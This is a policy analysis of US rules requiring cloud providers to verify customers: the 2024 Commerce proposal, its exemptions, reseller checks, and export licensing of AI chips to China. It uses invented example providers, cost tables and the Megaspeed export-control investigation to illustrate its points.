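Its weak point was the dollar condition. At $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million with 16-bit numbers but only $70 million with 8-bit numbers, so a developer could have avoided coverage by using the more efficient format. Raising the $100 million figure with inflation, as the bill required, would have made coverage even easier to avoid.

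### Ordinary customers

The main customer exemption in the 2024 cloud proposal is for Americans. The Department of Commerce explains that providers would collect basic details from every customer but verify only foreign ones. The rule's text is slightly narrower. It sets a minimum list of details for foreign customers and lets each provider decide what information it needs from everyone else to determine whether they are foreign. An American customer would lose the exemption by adding a foreign beneficial owner or reselling part of the account to a foreigner.

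Trade groups replied that most of the work is determining which customers are foreign. BSA expects that providers would have to examine documents in many languages and look up the owners of every business customer, including publicly traded companies. The GPU cloud from the earlier examples has 120 foreign customers and 180 American ones, mostly companies. If a review of a company's owners costs $500, checking the foreign customers costs $60,000, and confirming that the others are American at every level of ownership costs another $90,000. The carve-out saves the provider nothing, because it has to review every customer's owners to determine who is exempt.

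Commerce reasoned that the 2021 order deals only with foreign attackers, so it requires providers to verify only foreigners, and that many providers already collect the basic details needed to tell which customers are foreign. It left out national identification numbers because it thought verifying them would be unduly burdensome. It also let each provider choose its own methods, as long as those methods gave the provider a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. But Commerce wasn't sure the basic details would be enough, so it asked the public.

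Sorting customers by details such as address and payment card would work worst on the people it is meant to find. An honest customer, such as a German student who gives a Berlin address and pays with a German card, is easy to place. Someone who wants to avoid the check will claim to be American, and SIIA expects attackers to use false identities or rent through third parties.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also objects that the emergency-powers law behind the proposal covers only transactions in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest, and that there is no such interest when an American student rents from an American host. Commerce could answer that nobody can find the foreign interests without first asking every customer. No court has had to decide this because there is no final rule.

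The coalition would let a provider of business products treat a customer as American on any one of three grounds: an American IP address at sign-up, an American billing address, or the customer's own statement. Each of these is too easy to fake. A foreign hacker who has rented one American server can use its IP address to sign up for another. Requiring a signed statement and a matching payment card would still cost little, and would force an impostor to lie and find an American card. Stolen cards are easy to get, so this would deter only some attackers.

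Officials could also exempt customers whose identity is not in doubt. BSA suggested exempting governments that pose little risk, since the 2024 cloud proposal covers public agencies as well as businesses. A foreign tax office, for example, has no owners to verify and would be hard for most criminals to impersonate. American banks can already skip their identification procedures for government agencies, other regulated banks and companies listed on the main US stock exchanges. A similar list would spare cloud providers some of the most pointless ownership reviews. It would suit the rule about hackers better than the rule about training AI models, because a large listed company abroad might well train a powerful model.

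Banks may also skip identity checks on existing customers if they reasonably believe they know who those customers are. The 2024 cloud proposal covers existing accounts, so a provider would have to check even people who have rented from it for years without trouble. Exempting them would save a great deal of work at the start. But it would also give criminals a reason to buy old accounts, so a provider would need to check again when an account's payment details or usual location suddenly changed.

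### The three example providers

The table applies these carve-outs to the three invented providers. For the server host and the very large cloud, checking a foreign customer is assumed to cost $39, and checking an American customer is assumed to take two minutes of a manager's time. For the GPU cloud, checking any customer is assumed to cost $500.

| Carve-out | Server host | GPU cloud | Very large cloud |
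|---|---|---|---|
| Providers with revenue under $500 million | Exempt | Exempt | Not exempt |
| Accounts under $10,000 a year | Exempts nearly all accounts | Exempts few accounts | Probably exempts most accounts |
| Platforms and finished software | No effect | No effect | Exempts part of the business |
| Americans, on their own statement | Saves $55,000 | Saves $90,000 | Saves $5.5 million |
| Existing foreign customers | Saves $234,000 | Saves $60,000 | Saves $23.4 million |

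A rule about very large training runs can safely exempt the server host, which has no suitable chips. It could also exempt the GPU cloud, which has far fewer chips than SB 1047's cluster clause required, although it has more than four times the capacity that triggers the 2026 remote-access rule. The very large cloud would have to report, but only on the few customers whose invoices were large enough.

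The order is nearly reversed for a rule about hackers. The GPU cloud is the least likely of the three to attract them, because it sells expensive machines to a few hundred companies it probably knows by name. The server host is an obvious target, and exempting it by revenue or account size would leave its cheap servers open to anyone.

The other carve-outs could still save the host a lot of money. Checking all its current customers would cost about $289,000, or 12 percent of a year's revenue. If the rule exempted existing customers and accepted a statement and a matching card from Americans, the host would mainly have to check new foreign customers. That would cost $58,500 a year, or 2.4 percent of revenue, plus the cost of setting up the program.

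## Exempting providers that run an approved abuse-deterrence program

To avoid the customer checks, the server host could also apply for an exemption from the customer identification program (CIP) under section 7.306 of the 2024 cloud proposal. To qualify, it would need an abuse-deterrence program, which monitors what accounts do, regardless of who owns them, and responds to suspicious activity.

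### How a provider would apply

Only a US provider could apply, for itself or for one of its foreign resellers. The Department of Commerce explains that a provider could also request an exemption for a type of account or a class of customer, such as free trials or universities. The rule's text lets the Secretary of Commerce grant these exemptions, but the application procedure covers only requests for providers and resellers, so it is unclear how a provider would request one for its university customers.

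A provider applies by electronically submitting a written description of its program. The program must suit the provider's size and services and include "reasonable policies and procedures" for five tasks. Most of these tasks concern red flags, which are signs that someone may be using an account for an attack.

| Task | What the proposal asks for | What the server host might do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose red flags | Consider the types of account, how customers open and use them, past attacks and outside warnings | List new accounts that send thousands of emails in their first hour |
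| Detect them | Look for the chosen signs, sharing data with other providers where feasible | Count each account's outgoing connections |
| Respond | Contact the customer, reset passwords, suspend the account, call the police or decide that nothing is wrong | Block email and ask the customer to explain |
| Keep up to date | Revise the program as attacks and the business change | Add a red flag after each new kind of attack |
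| Run the program | Get approval from the board or a senior manager, train staff and oversee resellers | Have the owner approve it and train the support desk |

Before deciding, the Secretary would consult the heads of the Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the Director of National Intelligence. They would look at whether the program fits the provider, how well it handles red flags and whether the provider oversees its resellers effectively. A provider could also strengthen its application by giving investigators technical evidence about attacks and joining a consortium that shares warnings without exposing customers' data. Both steps are voluntary, but declining them would weaken the application.

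An exempt provider would have to keep its program current, tell Commerce about significant changes and send a notice every year. Commerce could revoke the exemption "at any time".

### Which duties the exemption would lift

| Duty under the 2024 cloud proposal | Effect of the provider's exemption |
|---|---|
| Run a CIP and keep its records | Lifted |
| Certify the CIP to Commerce every year | Lifted, with the yearly notice in its place |
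| Make sure foreign resellers run a CIP | Lifted only for resellers that have their own exemption |
| Undergo compliance assessments | Unclear |
| Obey orders restricting accounts from a particular country or person | Remains |
| Report foreign customers' large AI training runs | Remains |
| Pay penalties for violations and false statements | Remains |

Section 7.306 is unclear about whether exempt providers remain subject to compliance assessments. The paragraph describing the program keeps the assessments, but the paragraph on procedure lifts them. If the paragraph on procedure is correct, Commerce would lose the power to order an audit of an exempt provider and would depend mostly on what the provider chose to write in its yearly notice. Keeping the assessments seems better, because officials can't judge a monitoring program from a description.

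The duty to report AI training makes the exemption less valuable. A provider must file a report within 15 days of learning of a training run, and the report must include the foreign customer's name, address, payment details and beneficial owners. An exempt provider might never have collected some of these details, and would then have to get them before the deadline from a customer who might prefer not to give them. A sensible provider would therefore identify its largest foreign customers anyway. However, few providers have a customer large enough to trigger a report, and the reports may never be required now that Executive Order 14110 has been revoked.

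### Why behavior may reveal more than identity

A passport check helps a provider find out who opened an account, but it doesn't help against an attacker who later breaks into that account, because the customer on record is still a real and honest person. A monitoring program might detect the break-in if, for example, a florist's web server starts scanning the internet for weak passwords.

Monitoring also works on attackers who pass as Americans, because it treats American and foreign accounts alike. In *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023), the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, whose members come mostly from telecommunications and technology companies, lists several ways to pose as an American, including using American internet phone numbers, street addresses and hijacked IP addresses.

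Many providers already take some abuse-deterrence measures. *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* (Kelly and Saade, 2025) describes current practice based on a year of discussions with a working group made up mainly of providers. At sign-up, a provider compares details such as the customer's IP address, email domain and payment information. If they don't match, it may ask the customer to turn off a VPN or hold an identity document up to a camera. Later it pays special attention to accounts that are new, that have been idle for a long time or that resemble accounts it has closed for abuse. According to NSTAC, some providers also limit how many machines new customers can rent until they have built up a record.

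Under this approach, the provider still checks identities, but only those of customers who look suspicious. This is much cheaper than checking every foreign customer and more likely to reach an impostor.

Attackers can hide from monitoring too. Most providers can't see what runs on the machines they rent out, so they rely on network traffic, billing records and complaints. One member of the working group told Kelly and Saade that attackers now spread their work across several clouds, where the workloads are "very light and hard to detect". An account that sits idle for months and then relays a little traffic looks much like an ordinary small website.

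False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose that a share b of accounts belongs to attackers, and that the software flags a share d of those accounts and a share f of the honest ones. The share of flagged accounts that really belong to attackers is

(d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

If 20 of the server host's 20,000 accounts belong to attackers, b is 0.001. Software that catches 90 percent of attackers and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest accounts would flag 18 attackers and about 200 honest customers, so only 8 percent of the alarms would be correct. Closing every flagged account would do far more harm than good, so someone has to review each one. At Commerce's rate of $39 for 20 minutes, reviewing them all would cost about $8,500. Doing this every month with similar results would cost the host $102,000 a year, more than it would spend checking new foreign customers.

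Providers can also be sued for suspending an honest customer by mistake. NSTAC found that they have little legal protection when this happens, and that some smaller providers avoid looking for abuse because finding it could expose them to claims.

### What the advisory committee found

The White House asked the committee in December 2022 to study how foreign attackers misuse American infrastructure. The committee concluded that making providers verify foreign customers, as Executive Order 13984 proposed, "would be unlikely to decrease" that misuse. The attackers who worry investigators most, such as hackers working for governments, are also the best at evading identity checks. The committee heard that such a requirement could expand the market for stolen identities and drive some attackers to uncooperative providers abroad.

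This is informed opinion, not measurement. NSTAC acknowledged that nobody had shown it a rigorous study of the policy options and that it couldn't judge the overall scale of the abuse. The government officials who briefed it disagreed about customer checks. Some expected the checks to improve threat monitoring, while one reported having no data on whether they would be useful. Most NSTAC members also came from the industry that would have to pay for the checks.

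The finding also concerned a somewhat heavier requirement than Commerce later proposed. It referred to collecting national identification information, whereas the 2024 cloud proposal dropped identification numbers. This makes the checks cheaper but no harder to evade, so the committee's main argument still applies.

Instead of a general identity requirement, the committee recommended a task force of government and industry to document best practices for preventing abuse, including how to manage resellers. Commerce could then exempt providers that followed these practices. The task force would also look for ways to help small and medium-sized providers afford them. All of this would happen before Commerce issued any rule on collecting customer data.

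Commerce published its proposal four months after the report, without waiting for such a framework, and asked the public whether suitable best practices existed. The White House's cybersecurity plan, as the Cyber Policy Portal reproduces it, had called for the proposal to include standards for deciding which approach to prevention is "sufficient to qualify for an exemption". The proposal lists what a program must contain but gives little idea of how good the program has to be.

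### The objections

The executive order requires the rules to allow exemptions, but the 2021 commenters who opposed them raised a valid concern about records. The proposal is meant to help investigators find out, after an attack, who rented the server, and an exempt provider would have no duty to keep the details that identify its customers.

Kelly and Saade consider it more important to keep attackers off American networks than to have records of them afterward. That is reasonable, but Commerce could achieve most of both goals by requiring exempt providers to keep, for the same two years as other providers, whatever sign-up, payment and login details they already collect. Storing this data costs little compared with verifying it.

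The Internet Infrastructure Coalition supports an exemption in principle but found this one too vague to rely on. It asked for a deadline for decisions, examples of acceptable red flags and an explanation of how complex a program each kind of service needs. It also wanted industry to develop and test model programs before any rule took effect. The Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank where Kelly and Saade did their study, similarly asked for a list of minimum elements and time for providers to build a program in good faith in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024).

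Some vagueness may be justified, because attackers can read a published list of red flags as easily as providers can, and a detailed list soon goes out of date. Commerce could publish the minimum elements and keep the detailed signs confidential. Waiting for industry to agree on model programs could also cause delay, because providers that dislike the rule would have little reason to hurry.

A deadline for Commerce to decide on applications wouldn't help attackers, and without one, the exemption could be nearly useless. Commerce expected providers to comply within a year of a final rule, and the proposal doesn't pause that deadline while an application is pending. A provider still waiting for a decision after 12 months would need a working CIP, so it would have to pay for both the CIP and its abuse-deterrence program. Kelly and Saade recommend pausing the compliance deadline for providers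 making a genuine effort to qualify. Otherwise, they expect most providers to choose a CIP as the safer option.

Revocation has the same problem. Commerce would give a provider a written explanation and 30 days to object before fining it, but has not committed to either before revoking an exemption. Building a CIP at short notice could cost a small host more than the fine. Commerce needs to be able to act quickly if attackers have taken over a provider's machines, but in other cases it could give reasons, hear an appeal and allow several months to set up a CIP.

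The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also argued that a deterrence program could be more burdensome than a CIP, partly because one of the suggested red flags is suspicious identity information. The coalition said a provider would have to collect such information to look for it, which would cancel the benefit. This seems overstated, because the red flag is an example in the proposal and a provider already has a name and a payment card to examine. The coalition's broader worry about cost deserves more attention, especially because Commerce never estimated what a program would cost.

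### Who would save money

For each of the three example providers, the exemption saves money over five years if

5 × A < F + C₁ + 4 × C₂

where A is the yearly cost of the staff it must add to qualify, F is the cost of setting up a CIP, C₁ is the cost of checking all its customers in the first year and C₂ is the cost of checking new ones in each later year. The table uses the same prices per check as before and assumes that a quarter of the customers change every year. Each added employee costs $245,000 a year. The staff numbers are guesses, and the very large cloud needs relatively few additions because it would already have a large security team.

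| | Server host | GPU cloud | Very large cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks in the first year | $289,000 | $150,000 | $28.9 million |
| Checks in each later year | $72,000 | $38,000 | $7.2 million |
| Five years of checks, without set-up | $578,000 | $300,000 | $57.8 million |
| Added staff for the deterrence program | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Five years of added staff | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $12.3 million |

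The very large cloud saves about $46 million, and would still save money if it had to hire 47 people. The exemption is not financially worthwhile for the GPU cloud, because checking all of its 300 customers is cheap and the 2026 remote-access rule requires it to know who owns them anyway.

The server host is a close case. If the abuse-deterrence program needs a full-time employee, the exemption saves money only if setting up a CIP would cost more than about $650,000. If setup would cost only a few hundred thousand dollars, the host should choose the CIP. But the host presumably already has someone handling abuse complaints. If the program needs only half of one person's time beyond that, it would cost about $613,000 over five years, and the exemption would be cheaper.

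The exemption therefore favors large firms, though size isn't the only factor. It is worth most to a provider with many customers and an existing security team. SIIA and other trade associations asked Commerce to concentrate on deterrence programs instead of identity checks, and they didn't have to distinguish between members who would gain and members who wouldn't. Microsoft, which paid for part of the study by Kelly and Saade, is clearly among the providers likely to benefit.

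The very large cloud's exemption wouldn't cover its 400 foreign resellers, each of which would need a separate finding. Commerce allowed 20 staff hours for reviewing one notification, so at that rate the 400 reviews would take 8,000 hours, or about four people's work for a year, not counting the other agencies' reviews. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wants a provider's exemption to extend to all its resellers. That would be reasonable where the provider monitors the resold machines itself. A reseller usually knows its customers' names, but Kelly and Saade point out that it can't see what those customers do, so it would probably have to buy monitoring from the provider anyway.

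Small providers could also share the cost. If 50 hosts like the example shared a team of ten, each would pay $49,000 a year, or $245,000 over five years, less than half the cost of the checks. Under the proposal, the consortium is expected to offer smaller providers tools and expertise, but there is no provision for a provider to adopt a shared program as a reseller may adopt its supplier's CIP.

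Kelly and Saade propose building the consortium in stages. Members would first exchange advice and warnings, then test technology together, and eventually connect their detection systems. For the last stage they suggest federated learning, in which every member trains a copy of the same AI model on its own customers' data and sends back only the changes to the model. A small host that sees 20 attackers a year would gain a lot from federated learning because it has too few examples to train a good detector alone. Kelly and Saade would exclude government agencies from permanent membership, partly because customers might mistake the consortium for a surveillance program.

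### The validated end-user program for data centers

US export controls have used advance approval for much longer. A validated end-user is a foreign facility that the Bureau of Industry and Security has approved to receive certain controlled goods without a separate license for each shipment. The program began in 2007, and in October 2024 the bureau opened it to data centers that wanted advanced AI chips.

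The entry conditions were stricter than those in section 7.306. An operator had to disclose its owners and its current and expected customers, describe its physical and computer security, and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. Several agencies examined each application, and the US government could seek assurances from the host country. Approved operators then had to report regularly on their chips and how they used them.

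In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule split the program into two kinds of approval. Companies with headquarters in the United States or a close ally could seek a universal approval covering sites in most of the world. They had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. Other companies could seek a national approval for one country at a time, subject to the rising limits on installed computing power described earlier.

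No approval of a data-center operator under either version seems to have become public, and neither version lasted long enough to provide much evidence. The original ran for a little over three months before the split. Four months later, the bureau announced that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, so any company that had spent those months preparing an application had probably wasted its money.

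The bureau rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, and it is uncertain how much of the data-center program survives, so operators should check the current regulations before relying on it. Under the 2026 remote-access rule, the usual route for a data center above the 12 million TPP trigger is an ordinary license. Strong security and careful customer checks may help an applicant get one, but they don't exempt it from applying.

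The older part of the program provides a precedent for revocation. When the bureau withdrew the status of Samsung's and SK Hynix's chip factories in China in 2025, it gave them 120 days to obtain licenses. Cloud providers could reasonably ask for the same period if they lost their status.

### What to prepare and what to check

The data-center program asked who the customers were and sent inspectors, while section 7.306 mainly calls for a description of procedures. A good application for a cloud exemption would borrow from both and emphasize results more than either does.

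| Subject | What the applicant should prepare | What the official should check |
|---|---|---|
| Results | A year's figures on accounts flagged, accounts closed and hours taken to act on complaints | The full records for a random sample of cases |
| Detection | The list of red flags, with the attacks that led to each | Whether the provider notices test accounts that imitate an attack |
| Honest customers | The number of mistaken suspensions and how customers can appeal | How long those customers waited for an answer |
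| Resellers | A list of resellers and the terms of their contracts | Whether the provider can stop misuse on a resold machine |
| Large AI customers | The names and owners of the largest foreign customers | Whether the provider could file a training report within 15 days |
| Loss of the exemption | A simple CIP that it could start using | How many months the change would take |

Test accounts would probably reveal the most about how well a provider's program works. With the provider's consent, officials could open 20 accounts, use some of them to imitate spammers or password thieves without harming anyone, and record how many of those the provider caught and how quickly. A small host could take the same test as a very large cloud provider and wouldn't need a compliance department to pass.

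## Relying on identity checks done by resellers

A provider may not know who is using its machines if it has rented them to a reseller. The reseller deals with the final user, so it is the obvious company to check that user's identity. But the provider then relies on a check by a company that earns money from every customer it accepts.

### Who knows what

Rented computing often passes through four parties. A company that owns chips leases them to a cloud provider, the provider rents them to a reseller, and the reseller rents them to the final user.

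| Party | What it usually knows | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | How many chips it has, where they are and which company leases them | That company's customers |
| Cloud provider | Which machines each account uses, for how long, and which IP addresses connect to them | Who is behind a reseller's account |
| Reseller | Its customers' names, payment details and bills | What those customers run |
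| Final user | What it runs, for whom, and what else it rents | Often, whose chips it is using |

One company may own the chips and rent them out directly, or several resellers may stand between the provider and the user. To find out who was behind an attack, an investigator has to start with the provider and ask each company in turn.

### Checking twice or trusting one check

Suppose a reseller has 1,000 customers and each check costs $39, the Commerce Department's figure. The reseller spends $39,000 to check them all. If the provider repeats the checks, it spends another $39,000, and the customers have to send their documents to a second company they may never have heard of. Repeating the checks does little to catch a good forgery, because both companies are looking at the same passport. It helps mainly when the reseller did its checks badly or not at all.

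When the reseller's identity check is the only one, nobody would notice if a careless reseller let some false names through or a complicit one falsely certified that everything was in order.

Sampling is a cheaper way to find out. If a share b of the reseller's files are bad and the provider examines s of them at random, the chance of finding at least one bad file is about

1 − (1 − b)^s

If 5 percent of the files are bad, a sample of 60 will include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. Checking that sample costs $2,340. If each of the very large cloud's 400 foreign resellers had 1,000 customers, checking 60 files at every reseller would cost $936,000, compared with $15.6 million for checking every customer again.

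Sampling is good at catching carelessness, because it affects many files, but will probably miss a single front company. One false customer among 1,000 has a 6 percent chance of being in the sample. For AI training, the provider should therefore check every customer above a certain size and sample only the rest.

The provider should also choose the sample from its own records of running machines and ask the reseller to identify the customer renting each one. A dishonest reseller can leave a customer off a list, but that customer's running machines will still appear in the provider's records.

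Resellers understandably object to letting the provider read their customer files, because the provider usually sells to the public too and could use the files to take their customers. Privacy law may also limit what a reseller in Germany, for example, can send to an American company. An independent auditor could read the files instead and give the provider only the results.

### American resellers under the 2024 cloud proposal

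The Department of Commerce treats an American reseller as a provider, with the same duty to run a customer identification program (CIP). A company that is "only a reseller" could adopt its supplier's CIP by agreement.

This provision lets the reseller adopt a written program, but the reseller still has to find out which of its customers are foreign and verify them. The reseller saves most of the $9,440 that Commerce estimates for writing a CIP, and perhaps some of the cost of software if the supplier shares its own. The proposal doesn't seem to stop the reseller from paying its supplier to do the checks as well, but the reseller would still be responsible for them.

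The word "only" is also a problem. A small web host that resells a large cloud's servers and keeps one rack of its own isn't only a reseller, so it would apparently have to write its own CIP. Letting it adopt the supplier's CIP for the resold part of its business would not weaken security.

### Foreign resellers under the 2024 cloud proposal

Commerce has little direct power over a reseller in another country, so it would put the duty on the American provider. The provider could supply a foreign reseller only if the reseller had an exemption or ran a CIP that met American standards.

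The exemption for US persons hardly helps a foreign reseller. Nearly all of a German reseller's customers are foreign under the American definition, so it would have to verify nearly all of them, along with the owners of any that are businesses. An American competitor with mostly American customers would have to verify far fewer.

| Event | What has to happen | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce issues a final rule | Providers get their foreign resellers' CIPs in place | Up to one year, as Commerce expects |
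| A provider takes on a new foreign reseller | The provider certifies the reseller's CIP to Commerce | Before it supplies any service |
| A year passes | The provider collects updated information and certifies every foreign reseller's CIP again | Within a year of the last certification |
| Commerce asks for a reseller's CIP | The provider hands over a copy | 10 days |
| The provider knows that a reseller hasn't fixed a faulty CIP | The provider ends the relationship | 30 days |
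| A foreign reseller's customer starts a reportable AI training run | The reseller reports it to the provider | 15 days from the transaction or from learning of it |
| The same training run | The provider passes the report to Commerce | 30 days from the transaction |
| A reseller still fails to report training runs after a warning | The provider suspends service until it gets adequate assurances | None given |

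The two deadlines for training reports conflict. A reseller's 15 days can start when it learns of the run, but the provider's 30 days start with the transaction itself. If a reseller discovers on day 40 that a customer has been training a large model since day one, the provider has already missed its deadline before the reseller could have told it about the run. Counting the provider's 30 days from when it receives the reseller's report would solve this.

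Commerce is also inconsistent about when a provider must drop a reseller. It explains the proposal as requiring the provider to end the relationship within 30 days of receiving evidence that the reseller has failed to run a CIP. Under the rule's text, the provider must "take steps" to close the account when it receives the evidence, but the 30-day limit applies only if it knows the reseller hasn't fixed the problem, or if continuing the relationship would otherwise increase the risk of attacks. This more lenient version is better, because closing a reseller's account also cuts off its honest customers. But the last condition is so broad that a cautious provider might drop a reseller over one bad customer.

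It is equally unclear whether foreign resellers must periodically recheck their customers. Two provisions include the paragraph on periodic review among the resellers' duties, but two others omit it.

A more serious weakness is that the provider would have to certify a program without necessarily seeing how the reseller applies it. The yearly form covers the reseller's methods, its number of customers and details of the accounts it hasn't verified, but not customers' names or a sample of files. Commerce asked the public whether to require internal or outside audits but didn't propose any for resellers.

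A second reseller in the chain could defeat the identity checks. In one passage, Commerce describes a foreign reseller as someone with an account at a US provider. Under that definition, a company that rents from a foreign reseller and rents to others is just a customer. The first reseller would check that company, but nobody would have to check the company's own customers. Another passage refers to anyone who opens an IaaS account to resell, which might cover the second reseller. A final rule should make clear whether second resellers are covered.

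### Who is liable

A US reseller is liable for its own violations. Commerce could in principle also fine a foreign reseller, since the penalties apply to "any person", but the American provider is much easier to reach. The provider would itself be in violation if it continued to do business with a foreign reseller that has no working CIP.

The maximum civil penalty is $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If Commerce treated a $2 million reseller contract as the transaction, the provider could owe $4 million. A willful violation could bring a criminal fine of $1 million or, for an individual, 20 years in prison.

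Commerce expects unintentional violations to lead to civil penalties, so a provider that honestly believed its reseller could still face a fine. Deliberate ignorance wouldn't protect the provider either, because the proposal defines knowledge much as the export rules do.

These duties have also lost much of their legal basis, because the instruction to regulate foreign resellers came from Executive Order 14110, which has been revoked. Executive Order 13984 covers the identity of any foreign "lessee or sub-lessee", so Commerce could perhaps base part of the scheme on that order instead.

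### How banks rely on each other

American banks have had to identify the holders of all accounts opened since October 1, 2003, according to the FDIC's *Bank Secrecy Act Examination Procedures for Customer Identification Programs* (2004). The rule lets a bank rely on another financial institution, including an affiliate, to carry out any of the procedures in the bank's customer identification program. A bank can therefore delegate the identity checks themselves, but it isn't clear that an American cloud reseller could do so under the 2024 proposal.

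The Code of Federal Regulations' *Customer identification program requirements for banks* sets conditions for a bank to rely on another financial institution's identity checks. The customer must have, or be opening, an account or similar relationship with that institution. A federal financial regulator must supervise the institution, and federal law must require it to run an anti-money-laundering program. The institution must also sign a contract requiring it to certify every year that it runs that program and will carry out the agreed checks. The bank's reliance must also be reasonable in the circumstances.

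| Condition for banks | Could a US compute reseller meet it? | Could a foreign compute reseller meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Has its own relationship with the customer | Yes | Yes |
| Is under a federal regulator's supervision | Partly, if Commerce could inspect it | No |
| Has a legal duty to run a program | Yes, if Commerce issues a final rule | Not under US law, only under its contract |
| Signs a contract and certifies every year | Yes | Yes |
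| Is reasonable to rely on | Depends on its record | Depends on its record and on whether anyone can inspect it |

A foreign reseller can promise to do the checks and certify that it did them, but those are the easiest conditions for a dishonest company to meet. They provide more assurance in banking, because a regulator examines the institution doing the checks and can punish it for a false certificate. A bank in Singapore wouldn't qualify unless an American regulator supervised it.

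The comparison with banks is limited because two banks that share a customer each have some contact with that person, while a cloud provider may have none with its reseller's customers. The provider therefore needs outside evidence more than a bank does. Copying the banking conditions exactly would rule out every ordinary foreign reseller, which is too strict for a business that sells cheap web servers. An independent audit could replace American supervision for resellers that handle large amounts of compute, and supervision by a foreign regulator with similar rules might be acceptable in some countries.

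### Chip buyers in China

The US government already relies on checks by companies in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, 2026, made it easier to get licenses to export Nvidia's H200 and other chips below set performance limits to China and Macau. The bureau previously presumed it would deny these applications, but it now reviews each one individually if the exporter meets a list of conditions.

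One condition requires the exporter to obtain a description of the buyer's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures and give it to the bureau. The procedures must be designed to prevent remote access by prohibited users, such as military and intelligence bodies, weapons programs and companies on US blacklists. The exporter must also list any intended remote users that are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent companies are headquartered there.

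A buyer that rents out computing has to give further assurances through the exporter. Neither it nor its IaaS customers may give prohibited users access to the chips or to algorithms trained on them. They also need the bureau's permission to transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the license application.

In its summary, the bureau calls for "rigorous" KYC procedures, but the condition requires only a description of them and sets no minimum standard. The list of remote users covers those the buyer intends to serve, and the rule does not expressly require updates when new customers arrive. The bureau could add that requirement to an individual license.

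The incentives are also poor, because a Chinese cloud company would have to turn away its own country's military and tell an American exporter about its customers. The bureau promises to routinely confirm the exporters' certifications by any method it thinks appropriate, but an inspection in China would need the Chinese government's cooperation.

The rule is much stricter about checking hardware than about checking customers. An American laboratory with no financial stake in the deal must test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims. Although it is surely easier to give a false customer name than to disguise a chip, no independent party has to test the KYC procedures.

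The paperwork estimate suggests that the bureau planned little checking. It expected 100 more applications a year to add a burden of 28.3 hours, or 17 minutes per application, which is too little time to assess a cloud company's customer checks.

The bureau kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. As a result, a cloud company in Shanghai could have an easier time buying an H200 than its subsidiary in Singapore, even though American officials have a better chance of inspecting the machine in Singapore.

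### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing on Nvidia chips, shows how hard it can be to learn what happens beyond a direct customer. American officials are investigating whether it broke export controls but haven't announced a finding.

In a joint statement on November 16, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said Commerce had begun the investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed. The Justice Department then took charge of a criminal investigation. The statement refers to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" and announces no charges against Megaspeed.

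Nvidia's own checks had mixed results. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's reporting on them. In November 2025, Nvidia said its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. A month later, it said it had checked more warehouses that held the missing hardware, but gave no number. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

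Bloomberg also found that Nvidia had told officials its hardware partners sold Megaspeed 50,000 fewer chips than they actually did. According to Malaysian trade records, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after the sales ban. The chips could have come from another seller, so the records don't show that Nvidia broke its own ban. But a chip maker that sells through partners has the same problem as a cloud provider with resellers, and visiting a warehouse is a weak check unless someone compares serial numbers with a complete list of sales.

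The identity of Megaspeed's customers is also disputed. Reuters reviewed records of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, totaling about $13.3 billion. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* that the total includes deposits, amendments and overlapping deals, so it doesn't measure completed sales. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, appears repeatedly as a customer. It agreed to refundable deposits of $2.12 billion and $1.52 billion in March 2025, under a computing contract that runs until March 2028.

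A separate agreement, worth $1.1 billion, added 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity. If the contract counted 16-bit operations, that is about 717 million TPP, or 60 times the trigger in the 2026 remote-access rule. If it counted 4-bit operations with sparsity, which gives the highest advertised speed for a chip, the total is still about 90 million TPP. A data center that supplied this much to an Alibaba subsidiary today would be far above the trigger in either case.

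In 2025, the trigger didn't exist and renting out computing power didn't count as an export, so Apex may have been a lawful customer. The Reuters records don't show that hardware reached China, who ultimately used the computing power or whether Chinese companies used it remotely. Reuters also couldn't determine which deals Megaspeed fulfilled or whether anyone had obtained the export licenses that some deals might have needed.

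On November 23, 2026, the bureau added Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies to the Entity List, its export blacklist. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the stated reason, a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorized users. The listing is a judgment about risk and doesn't include a finding that any diversion took place. The companies now need a license for any item covered by US export rules, and the bureau will normally refuse it.

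Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous", denied any diversion and promised to use all legal avenues, according to Liang (2026), in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*. The article also reports that Apex's registered address is in a building that Alibaba leases. An ordinary identity check would therefore have found the parent company in minutes, but it wouldn't have revealed where the hardware went or who used it after Apex.

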